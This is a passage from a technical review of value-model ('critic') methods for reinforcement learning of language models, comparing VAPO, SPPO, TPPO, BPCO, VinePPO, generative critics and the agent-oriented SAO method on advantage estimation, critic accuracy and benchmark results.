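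A perfect critic's TD residual is the true advantage, so $\lambda = 0$ would be best for answers of every length. This contradicts Yue and colleagues' argument that a fixed $\lambda$ may suit answers of different lengths poorly even if the critic is perfect. The reason to adapt $\lambda$ is that the critic makes errors. Making the look-ahead distance proportional to the answer's length is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is not derived from an analysis of those errors.

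VAPO started from the Qwen2.5 32B base model, without any fine-tuning on examples. It scored 60.4% on AIME 2024 within 5,000 gradient steps, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60% to 61%. Besides the critic's pretraining and the two changes to $\lambda$, it has four further modifications:

- A higher upper limit for PPO's clipping, 1.28 instead of 1.2, lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.
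- The loss gives every token in the batch equal weight, so long answers count for more.
- An additional loss trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers.
- Each batch contains 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, instead of one answer to each of 8,192.

The researchers removed the seven modifications one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
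| Without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without the imitation loss | 54 |
| Without several answers per prompt | 55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Without value pretraining, the answers collapsed again, as they had under ordinary PPO. Without decoupled GAE, the score fell to 33, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the fading reward. This drop supports using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's target, which the VC-PPO experiment probably did not show. Later methods such as best practice critic optimization (BPCO) adopted the same target. The seven drops add up to 123 points, but VAPO scores only 55 points higher than ordinary PPO, so the modifications depend on each other and the drops do not measure their separate contributions.

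DAPO, a critic-free method, scored 50 with the same base model. VAPO's ten-point lead can't all be credited to the critic, because removing the imitation loss, which doesn't involve the critic, lowers VAPO's score by six points. VAPO without the length-adaptive $\lambda$ scored 45, less than DAPO. In these experiments, then, a critic was only worth having with the right settings. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) later reported 62 with the same base model and a critic, using windows of 8,000 tokens for answers of up to 24,000. Its listed settings include $\lambda = 0.95$. If that value applied to the policy, a high score doesn't require a length-adaptive $\lambda$.

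Shao and Cheng (2025) argue in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, without running experiments, that no choice of $\lambda$ can make up for a critic that fails to detect important steps. If the critic's prediction barely changes when the policy makes a decisive mistake, the TD residual at that token is close to zero, and $\lambda$ only determines how GAE combines the residuals. They expect critics to miss such mistakes often, because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, while a single wrong step can ruin a whole chain of reasoning. The limit on what $\lambda$ can do follows directly from the GAE formula, but how often critics miss these mistakes is an empirical question.

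### Using the critic only as a baseline

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the reward from fading by setting $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic. They started the critic from the Qwen2.5 base model with a random value head, rather than from a reward model. They also left out the KL penalty and rewarded only correct answers. They report that their 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek's GRPO-trained version of the same base model on AIME 2024, another set of mathematics problems and a set of science questions, with a tenth of the training steps.

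Hu and colleagues report that PPO was stable across model sizes without further modifications. This is plausible, because at $\lambda = 1$ even a badly wrong critic adds only noise, so a poor initial critic cannot bias the policy towards ending its answers early. Training could also tolerate a lot of noise, because each policy update used 64 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 answers. The critic took 12 gradient steps on the same answers, with a learning rate five times the policy's, which helped it improve quickly.

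This approach keeps differences in credit between the tokens of an answer, but it gives up the noise reduction that comes from bootstrapping.

The evidence is mixed on whether that is a good trade. Hu and colleagues found $\lambda = 1$ ideal for training at scale, while Yuan and colleagues lost 12 points on AIME when they raised the policy's $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1. Yue and colleagues objected that Open-Reasoner-Zero only matched critic-free methods. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, since large batches average out noise but not bias. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, $\lambda = 1$ scored almost the same as the length-adaptive setting with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size.

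### Bootstrapping only at segment boundaries

A middle course is to bootstrap less often. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, divide each answer into segments and let credit fade only where a new segment begins. Within a segment, policies usually find the next token easy to predict. The method therefore places a boundary at every token to which the policy gave a probability below 0.2, on the assumption that such tokens often introduce a new step of reasoning. The backward pass becomes

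$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat{A}_{t+1},$$

where $\lambda_t$ equals $\lambda$ if the next token starts a segment and 1 otherwise. An answer of 1,000 tokens with 20 boundaries would keep a reward weight of $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ at the first token, instead of $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

In the earlier four-token example, the predictions were 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, and the reward was 1. Suppose the third token starts a new segment and $\lambda = 0.5$. The advantages are then 0.15, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.2, whereas ordinary GAE gives 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The only bootstrapped prediction is the 0.3 at the segment boundary. The other predictions serve only as baselines, so their errors cause no bias.

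Tokens still receive different amounts of credit, and the method can penalise a bad step even if the answer recovers later. But credit is less precise within a step, where a wrong token shares the credit for a correction that follows it.

Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with 4,096 answers per step and pretrained critics. The average score over four test sets was 41.0% for their method, segmental estimation, 38.9% for PPO with a length-adaptive $\lambda$ ($\alpha = 0.2$), 38.8% for PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and 38.1% for GRPO. The GRPO score is from step 400, after which GRPO's performance fell, and the others are from step 600. Segmental estimation also did better than GRPO and PPO with $\lambda = 1$ on models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on programming and science problems. The two PPO scores are nearly equal, which is further evidence that a length-adaptive $\lambda$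 performs about the same as $\lambda = 1$ with large batches.

To test their advantage estimates, the researchers sampled 32 continuations from the start and the end of selected stretches of text and used the difference in success rate as a reference. Their estimates correlated with this reference better than GAE's did at any $\lambda$ they tried. However, the reference assigns one value to all the tokens in a stretch, which may favour a method that works with segments. The researchers also prove that longer segments lower an upper bound on the bias, but this gives the method limited support because the proof assumes segments of equal length, which did not improve training efficiency in their preliminary experiments. The benefit seems to come from where the boundaries are, not just from having fewer of them.

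### Valuing only the prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, abandon predictions for partial answers altogether. Their critic reads only the prompt $s_p$ and predicts the probability $V(s_p)$ that the policy will answer it correctly. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage,

$$\hat{A} = R - V(s_p).$$

The reward does not fade, because there is no sum over tokens. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, as in GRPO, but a learned prediction replaces the group average, so one answer per prompt is enough.

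The researchers chose this design because the token-level critics they examined distinguished correct from incorrect answers only near the end, which they call the tail effect. They object that the advantages of correct answers then vanish towards the end, but this is reasonable in itself because the last tokens matter little once the outcome is practically settled. The more serious fault is that the critic does not react to mistakes in the middle of the reasoning, so it does not help assign credit to individual tokens.

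SPPO had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks with both models tested, but its lead over GRPO was small.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO (λ = 1) | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, 8 answers per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO, 1 answer per prompt | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic | not tested | 58.6 |

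Wang and colleagues report that SPPO reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast, mainly because it generates fewer answers. A small critic did no worse than a large one, presumably because judging the difficulty of a problem is easier than following a solution to it. Using the small critic also reduced memory use by 12.8%.

Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to bias in token-level credit. But they ran PPO with $\lambda = 1$, where the critic's errors do not bias the policy gradient, so noise or unstable training is a likelier explanation. They also did not compare SPPO with VC-PPO or VAPO, so a well-prepared token-level critic might still do better than SPPO.

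SPPO's baseline is imprecise. On 200 prompts, the critic's predictions correlated at 0.64 with the policy's success rate over 64 answers. The critic predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for problems it almost always solved. Every token of a failed answer to a problem the policy cannot solve therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5, whereas GRPO would give it exactly zero. These penalties cancel out on average, but they add noise to each batch.

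## How accurately critics judge an unfinished answer, and what improves them

SPPO's designers gave up predicting the value of partial answers because the critics they examined missed mistakes in the middle of the reasoning. Researchers can test directly how common this is, because a language model can resume writing from any prefix. They give the policy the prefix, let it write $n$ separate continuations and count how many succeed. The success rate is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's true value $V$, with a standard error of

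$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}.$$

If a prefix has even odds of success, the standard error of its estimated success rate is about 0.03 with 256 sampled continuations and 0.125 with 16. Accurate estimates take a lot of compute, so researchers mostly use them to check a critic on a small sample of prefixes. They can measure how close the critic's predictions are to the estimates, but they learn more about credit assignment by testing whether it can pick the best of several next steps and whether its prediction moves in the right direction as the answer progresses.

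### Standard critics often miss which way the value moves

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested a critic trained alongside DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. They compared the critic's predictions with value estimates from 256 continuations of each reasoning step. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the estimate rose gradually during training, but only to 65%. The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones. When the researchers sampled five next steps from the same prefix, for most of training the critic picked the best one about as often as random guessing would.

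Yet this critic looked well trained, with an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. Both findings can hold because a critic can reach a high explained variance just by predicting how hard each problem is. This critic had many chances to learn that, since training went through the same problems eight times, with eight answers per problem each time.

The critic's errors were larger later in the answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the early steps, which resemble each other more, and could not generalise to the later ones. The errors may also grow because an answer's true value moves towards 0 or 1 as it progresses. If the model solves a problem half the time, a critic that always predicts 0.5 is right at the start of the answer but wrong by 0.5 at the end.

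The *TPPO* paper by Wang and colleagues tests whether the critic's prediction rises and falls with the estimated value of an unfinished answer. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with ordinary PPO and took eight answers to each of 64 prompts at five checkpoints. At nine points in each answer, they estimated the value with 128 continuations. Between neighbouring points, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the estimate 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. One answer correctly derived $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then wrongly gave $x = 0$ as the only solution. The estimated value fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

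This test counts a change of 0.01 as much as a change of 0.99, so a critic could detect the few decisive mistakes and still score close to 50%. Many of the changes are also so small that sampling noise determines their measured direction. At the last checkpoint, only 1,339 of the 1,991 non-zero changes were larger than one standard error, so even a perfect critic would score well below 100%. But noise does not fully explain the result. In a separate test with a fixed policy, leaving out the smaller changes raised a standard critic's score only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

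A larger critic may not be more accurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of a fixed policy, with ten runs for each size. The average error was about the same at every size and varied widely between runs. Liu and colleagues had found that larger critics produced better policies, but they measured the policy's final accuracy, not the critic's errors.

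### Sampling continuations instead of training a critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with Monte Carlo estimates during training. It divides each answer into reasoning steps and samples nine continuations from the start of each step. A step's advantage is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and every token in the step receives this number. If seven of nine continuations succeed before a step and two of nine after it, the step's tokens get 2/9 − 7/9 = −0.56. The policy does not train on these continuations. The estimate equals the true advantage on average even with one continuation per step, and more continuations reduce the noise.

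The researchers trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K. They kept all the settings they had tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in every case, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Each training step took up to twice as long as with PPO for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best result in 2.8 times fewer steps with the larger model and nine times fewer with the smaller one, so the total time fell by factors of 1.5 and 3 respectively. With the smaller model, nine continuations per reasoning step gave higher accuracy than one or three, and reached it sooner.

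These experiments are good evidence that inaccurate critics limit PPO's performance. As a practical replacement, though, VinePPO suits short answers best. Both the number of steps and the length of each continuation grow with the answer, so the computation grows with the square of the length. For answers of 2,048 tokens, with steps of 120 tokens and four continuations per step, Shan and colleagues estimate that the policy generates about 34 tokens of continuations for each token of the answer, and that one iteration takes 4.3 times as many operations as PPO. For answers of 8,192 tokens, the same formula gives a factor of about 16.

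Other methods get feedback on intermediate steps from extra supervision. Wang and colleagues group Hista and Numca, which Chen, Dong and colleagues presented in 2026, with methods that typically need labels for individual steps or an additional reward model.

### Removing sources of instability: BPCO

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, kept the critic and looked for the settings that make training with it unstable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach almost full reward on such a small set, so a failure points to a fault in the optimisation. They started from verl's June 2026 code and changed one component at a time to produce their recipe, best practice critic optimization (BPCO).

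The first change concerns the policy. PPO's clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with a probability of 0.90 can fall to 0.72. Divergence PPO (DPPO) limits the absolute change instead:

$$\left|\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

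With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, the rare token could rise to 0.101 and the common one could fall to 0.80. As in PPO, clipping only removes the incentive to go further. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, while DPPO remained stable. A critic's errors cause no bias at $\lambda = 1$, so the critic does not cause every collapse. At $\lambda = 0.99$, where its errors do cause bias, DPPO also became unstable. Qi and colleagues kept this setting to stress-test the next changes.

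They then restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. An ordinary value head can output any number, even if every reward is 0 or 1. BPCO converts the head's output $z$ into

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

The critic's output can be restricted to the range of possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the restriction changes an output of 0 to 0.5, an output of 1 to 0.75 and an output of 10 to 0.97. The unrestricted critic had predicted values outside the range, and the policy's training was unstable. The training reward approached 1 after the restriction was added.

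Next, they trained the critic on observed rewards, as VC-PPO does. At $\lambda = 0.99$, when 500 tokens are still to come, the observed reward has only about 0.7% of the weight in the critic's target, and the critic's own later predictions have the rest. A critic can therefore match such targets without being able to forecast the reward. With these targets, explained variance quickly rose almost to 1 while the policy's training was still unstable. With observed rewards as the target, explained variance settled at a more plausible level, and training became steadier and faster.

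BPCO also does not normalise the advantages. Suppose a policy answers 99% of problems correctly and the critic always predicts 0.99. Correct answers then get an advantage of +0.01 and wrong ones −0.99, so the average update is small, which is appropriate for a policy with little left to learn. Normalising divides these advantages by their standard deviation, 0.0995, which gives about +0.1 and −10. In the small test, removing normalisation left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on problems outside the training set. The last change is a length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$.

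Qi and colleagues then trained the same model on 40,300 problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. They compared BPCO with a critic-based method that already used observed-reward targets and a length-adaptive $\lambda$, and with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. All three used DPPO and the same number of answers, but Dr. GRPO sampled 16 per prompt and the others sampled one. BPCO had the best results in training and on AIME 2025. Its critic also had a higher explained variance than the other critic, this time measured against observed rewards.

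Results were less consistent on two larger, 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, BPCO did better than Dr. GRPO, while the older critic-based method stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps. On the base version, BPCO and Dr. GRPO performed about equally well. These comparisons use the same number of answers for each method but, as the researchers acknowledge, don't count the critic's memory and compute.

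In the larger experiment, the restricted range mattered more than the raw advantages. Removing the restriction made the reward rise more slowly and lowered AIME accuracy. Normalising the advantages again made only a modest difference, probably because the policy was still far from perfect.

### Adding up increments in log-odds

Wang and colleagues also keep predictions between 0 and 1, but their critic predicts changes in value. For a 0-or-1 reward, the value of a prefix is the probability of success, and each new token is a piece of evidence about the outcome. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of success as the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

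$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} \times \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

In the earlier addition example, the value after "47 + 38 =" was 0.80, so the odds of success were 4 to 1. The wrong "75" comes next in 1.6% of the continuations that succeed and in 56% of those that fail. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these two rates, 1/36, gives odds of 1 to 9, which correspond to the value of 0.10 after the wrong token. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds start at 1.39, and the wrong token adds −3.58.

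Tracking-value PPO (TPPO) builds this addition into the critic. At each position the critic outputs a number $f_\phi(s_i)$, and its prediction is

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\right),$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. The first output sets the value of the prompt, and each later one is the increment for a new token. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the prediction at every position and the final outcome, so the increments need no labels of their own. Each increment affects all later predictions, and its gradient is the sum of their errors, divided by the length of the answer. The critic needs no more answers than in ordinary PPO.

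Bayes' rule describes the true values, but the researchers note that it does not guarantee that the critic learns the correct increments. Summing increments only changes which sequences of values are easy to learn, since a critic that predicts each value separately could produce the same sequences.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests, with eight training answers per prompt.

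| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| PPO (λ = 1) | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

TPPO scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than PPO. With one answer per prompt, it gained 7.5 points on the larger base model. It also raised Qwen3.5-9B's average on five programming tests by 7.0 points.

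Better tracking of the value does not seem enough to explain gains of this size. Wang and colleagues compared critics on a fixed policy, so that differences between policies would not affect the results. A standard critic trained with cross-entropy predicted the direction of change correctly 50.7% of the time, and TPPO's critic 52.7%. The improvement is probably real, but TPPO's critic was still wrong about almost half the changes.

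During joint training, TPPO's lead after the first checkpoint was larger, at 4 to 7 percentage points in the direction of changes and 15 to 20 points in the sign of the advantages. The second lead is weak evidence about the critics, because at $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - V$, and any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 makes it positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. The reference advantage, which uses the Monte Carlo estimate, is zero when all the continuations end like the original answer, and these cases count as disagreements.

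Such settled prefixes seem to be more common in the PPO-trained policy's answers. At the last checkpoint, the estimated value did not change between neighbouring points in 51% of cases for PPO and 32% for TPPO. This 19-point gap equals TPPO's lead in the sign of the advantages, and the gap and the lead are within two points of each other at all five checkpoints. Most of that lead therefore probably reflects a difference between the policies' answers.

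The critic's outputs also suggest that it rarely pinpoints a mistake. The paper reports that the critic's first output averages −0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so it gives almost every prompt a value of about 0.49, however hard the problem. The later increments have a standard deviation of about 0.002, so a typical token shifts the prediction by at most about 0.0005. Raising the prediction from 0.49 to 0.89 would take about 1,000 such increments in the same direction. This critic cannot register a sudden error like the one in the $\sin^2 x$ example unless a few increments are far larger than the rest.

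Much of the gain more likely comes from steadier training. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, and a slowly changing prediction between 0 and 1 avoids the extreme advantages that an unrestricted critic can cause. TPPO's policy gradients were smaller than PPO's, and its next-token choices stayed varied for longer. But the restricted range alone is not enough. A standard critic with a sigmoid and cross-entropy improved on PPO but did not match TPPO, and the cumulative critic did much worse with squared error than with cross-entropy.

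Tracking may still help. TPPO also did better than PPO in two settings where the policy relies directly on predicted changes in value. In one, $\lambda$ was 0.95, and in the other, each segment's advantage was the predicted change in value across it.

### Classifying instead of regressing

*Start Classifying* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the value head's single output with a probability for each of 101 narrow bins, which cover the range from −0.1 to 1.1 for mathematics. The critic's prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between the probabilities and a target distribution. In the HL-Gauss version, the target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward, covering two or three bins. GAE and the policy update stay the same, and the larger head adds almost no parameters or time.

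The correct value minimises squared error as well as the classification loss, so any advantage of classification must come from helping the critic get closer to that value in practice. Zhou and colleagues point out that with a single output, the gradient from one example can change the hidden state in only one direction, whereas 101 outputs allow many. They also expect smooth targets to make optimisation easier by discouraging extreme probabilities. They present both ideas as plausible mechanisms, not a full explanation.

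They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at $\lambda = 1$ and averaged its accuracy over five sets of competition problems.

| Critic | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9 |
| Two bins (success or failure) | 15.5 |
| 101 bins, target in the nearest bin | 14.9 |
| 101 bins, target split between the two nearest bins | 17.6 |
| 101 bins, bell-curve target (HL-Gauss) | 18.7 |

DAPO, which uses no critic, scored 16.0. HL-Gauss also beat squared error by 1.9 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and by 2.2 points on questions that required a search engine. Classification alone did not raise average accuracy, since neither the two-bin critic nor the nearest-bin version beat squared error.

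The evidence for the bell curve is weaker than it looks in the table. The rewards here are always 0 or 1, and for both values the split target puts about 92% of the probability in the nearest bin and 8% in its neighbour, which is almost the same as putting all of it in the nearest bin. Yet the scores for these two targets are 2.7 points apart, so chance differences between runs may be larger than HL-Gauss's lead over the split target. That lead also depended on the width of the curve, because HL-Gauss scored 17.0 with a curve a third wider, below the split target.

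The calibration results are clearer. Zhou and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the outcomes of 256 continuations from prefixes of answers to AIME 2024 problems. HL-Gauss reduced the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, by 19%. The improvement was largest for prefixes more likely to fail than succeed, where the score fell from 0.296 to 0.121. The squared-error critic was too optimistic about these prefixes, so it gave wrong answers an average advantage of −0.60 and correct ones only +0.23. With HL-Gauss, the averages were −0.47 and +0.46.

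The researchers treat this symmetry as a sign of a better learning signal, but an accurate critic produces it only if about half the answers succeed. If 20% succeeded, the advantages of correct answers should on average be four times the size of those of wrong answers, so that the two groups balance. Calibration is therefore a better test of the critic than symmetry.

### Critics that reason before they predict

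A standard critic has to judge a partial solution in a single pass through the network. Shan and colleagues argue that this may be impossible in some cases, because a transformer performs a fixed number of sequential operations per pass, while computing a value can require more of them as the problem grows. The theory they rely on concerns specially constructed decision problems, so it does not show that values in school or competition mathematics are this hard to compute. Their finding that larger standard critics were no more accurate is more direct evidence, though poor training could also explain it.

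Their generative critic keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. It reads the problem and the partial solution, writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. The prompt also states the policy's size and its recent average reward. The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then trains it with a reward of

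$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2,$$

where $r$ is the outcome of the policy's answer and $\hat v$ is the critic's prediction. The average of this reward is highest at the true value, for the same reason that squared error is lowest there.

The 8-billion-parameter critic became more accurate than GPT-5 only after the second stage of training. It had a mean squared error of 0.137 after imitating GPT-5 and 0.051 after reinforcement learning. GPT-5 had an error of 0.129, even with the information about the policy. Skill at mathematics is therefore not enough for this task, because a critic also has to estimate how likely a particular policy is to fail, and GPT-5 had little evidence about that.

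With the policy fixed, generative critics had lower errors than standard critics at every model size, and their errors fell as size increased. In another test, both kinds of critic had to choose the best of several next segments.

| Number of candidates | Random guess | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

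The standard critic did better than chance here, unlike the one that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested, perhaps because the policy it was judging did not change. The generative critic was more accurate than the standard critic, especially on unfamiliar problems. Its error was 20% lower on the kind of problem used in training, 52% lower on AIME 2024 and 49% lower on science questions.

The benefit to the policy was much smaller. After 200 training steps with Qwen3-8B-Base, a single run with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests. Three runs of VC-PPO scored 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%, so the generative critic was 0.7 points above the best of them. Three runs of GRPO averaged 50.0%. These experiments used $\lambda = 1$, where a better critic can only reduce noise. A lower $\lambda$ would make more use of the accurate predictions, but Shan and colleagues did not test one.

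They estimate that an iteration takes 2.1 times as many operations as PPO with a standard critic. The critic writes about 300 tokens for every 120 tokens of the answer, or roughly 10,000 tokens for an answer of 4,000. Elapsed time probably increases by a factor of more than 2.1, because generating text uses the hardware inefficiently. Judging fewer, longer segments would reduce the computation but make the credit coarser.

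### Critics that can see the answer

The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. For mathematics, Qi and colleagues add the reference answer or an official solution to the critic's input, while the policy still receives only the problem. They also mention systems for the computer game StarCraft II whose critics had access to the hidden parts of the game during training.

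Giving the critic information hidden from the policy adds no bias if, given the prefix, that information is independent of the token the policy chooses next, because the baseline is then the same whichever token comes next. A reference answer meets this condition because the prompt determines the answer. Providing it doesn't change the true value of a prefix, but may make that value easier for a critic of limited ability to estimate.

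Information about how the policy's own answer continues does not meet the condition. In the addition example, a critic that could see the final total of 100 would predict failure before the policy had written the wrong "75". At $\lambda = 1$, the wrong token would then get an advantage of about 0 instead of −0.80, so the policy would not learn to avoid it. Even with a hint that meets the condition, any remaining errors in the critic's later predictions still cause bias when $\lambda$ is below 1.

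In the experiment with 40,300 problems, giving the critic the reference answer raised its explained variance, sped up training and improved the policy's accuracy on AIME 2025. Official solutions also helped a little, although they were available for only 7,300 of the problems. On the small set of 1,460 problems, the policy learned faster when the critic had the reference answer, but it also overfitted sooner.

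Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on open-ended requests, for which another language model graded each answer against a written list of criteria. BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, which eventually caught up. Showing the criteria to the critic raised its explained variance again, but this time it did not improve the policy. The researchers suggest that the task may have been simple enough for the critic to work well without the criteria.

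## Critics for agents that act over many turns

An agent issues a command, reads the tool's output and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of turns. An early plan, a tool call and a late mistake may all share one final reward, so separate credit for each token could help more here than in a single answer. But the main reason Hou and colleagues give for bringing back the critic is that groups of rollouts are awkward to collect when each rollout is an agent's attempt at a task.

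### Why groups suit agents badly

Training for agents is often asynchronous, with some GPUs generating rollouts while others train on the finished ones. GRPO loses part of the benefit of this setup because each group has to wait for its slowest attempt. The policy keeps changing during the wait, so the attempts that finished early come from an outdated version by the time training uses them. Policy lag is the number of versions they are behind.

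In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the time lost to waiting by training a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. On eight GPUs, 500 steps of GRPO took 39.6 hours with the better of two ways of dividing the GPUs between generation and training. Training with a critic and one rollout per problem took 35.5 hours and had a smaller policy lag. Both methods used 128 rollouts per step, and the critic-trained policy ended up producing longer ones. In this experiment, waiting for groups of rollouts to finish therefore took more time than training a second network.

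Some settings allow only one attempt. For example, an assistant talking to a real user gets one reaction to its reply and cannot restart the conversation seven more times to form a group of eight attempts.

When the history of a very long task no longer fits into the model's context window, the agent's software may compact it by replacing earlier turns with a summary. One attempt then becomes several training sequences that start from different text. Suppose one attempt fails with reward 0 and produces one sequence, while another succeeds with reward 1 and produces four. The average reward is 0.5 over attempts but 0.8 over sequences. With a baseline of 0.5, each successful sequence gets +0.5 and the failed one gets −0.5, so the positive credit outweighs the negative. A baseline of 0.8 balances the credit, but only because the longer attempt counts four times. A critic predicts the reward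 to be expected from a particular summary, which neither average estimates.

### SAO: one rollout per task

Hou and colleagues call their method, which trains on one attempt per task, Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO).

A long attempt may contain tokens from several versions of the policy, because the program updates the copy that generates them during the attempt. SAO therefore stores the probability the policy gave each token when generating it, and divides the token's current probability by the stored one. If the ratio falls outside a fixed interval, 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments, SAO leaves the token out of the update. PPO's clipping excludes fewer tokens. For example, PPO still trains on a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its stored value, while SAO discards it.

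With one rollout per task there is no group average, so the critic has to supply the baseline. Hou and colleagues changed its training in three ways:

- The critic takes two gradient steps for every step of the policy, so that it can keep up with the policy's changes.
- Its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stay frozen. The critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the excess came from these layers.
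- Value pretraining uses far more data than before, because a poorly prepared critic was a major bottleneck.

The critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, and the policy's advantages use VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 1.5$.

### GAE that skips tool output

An agent's history contains tokens that the policy did not write. SAO leaves them out of the GAE calculation and connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. If $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the positions of the tokens the policy wrote, then

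$$\delta_{u_j} = r_{u_j} + \gamma V(s_{u_{j+1}}) - V(s_{u_j}), \qquad \hat{A}_{u_j} = \delta_{u_j} + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{u_{j+1}}.$$

Suppose that in the earlier four-token example, the first two tokens are a command to run some tests, the tool returns the single token "failed", and the last two tokens are a successful repair. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first command token, 0.6 before the second, 0.3 after "failed" and 0.8 before the final token. The reward is 1.

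With SAO's rule, the second command token has a residual of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the four advantages are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2, as before. Suppose instead that GAE also ran through the tool's output, and that the critic had predicted 0.9 just before it, on the assumption that the tests would pass. The second command token would then get +0.15 instead of 0, because it would receive credit for the prediction of 0.9, even though the prediction fell to 0.3 right after the tool's output.

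Long tool outputs would also reduce the final reward's weight in earlier advantages. At $\lambda = 0.99$, 500 tokens of tool output would cut that weight to 0.7% of what it would otherwise be. At $\lambda = 1$ the two calculations agree, because all the predictions in between cancel. Both SAO and verl apply this rule.

Skipping the tool's output still leaves the tool's randomness in the residual. Bai and colleagues show that even an exact critic's residual then equals the token's advantage plus a random term for the tool's response. If a server times out, for example, the timeout lowers the residual for the last token of the command. This effect averages out over many attempts, but it adds noise that single answers do not have.

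### SAO against GRPO

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with Python, and compared SAO with a version of GRPO that used the same clipping rule and number of rollouts. SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and GRPO scored 93.5%. SAO led by 4.0 to 4.3 points on three other mathematics tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the score rose from 23.0% before training to 29.8% with SAO and 27.0% with GRPO.

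The leads are consistent but modest. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 3.8 points is about one problem, although each score averages 16 evaluation runs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so 2.8 points is 14 tasks. The paper reports no repeated training runs. The two methods were about equal on the mathematics tests for the first 400 steps, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the difference.

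The researchers also changed parts of SAO's training.

| Version | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) |
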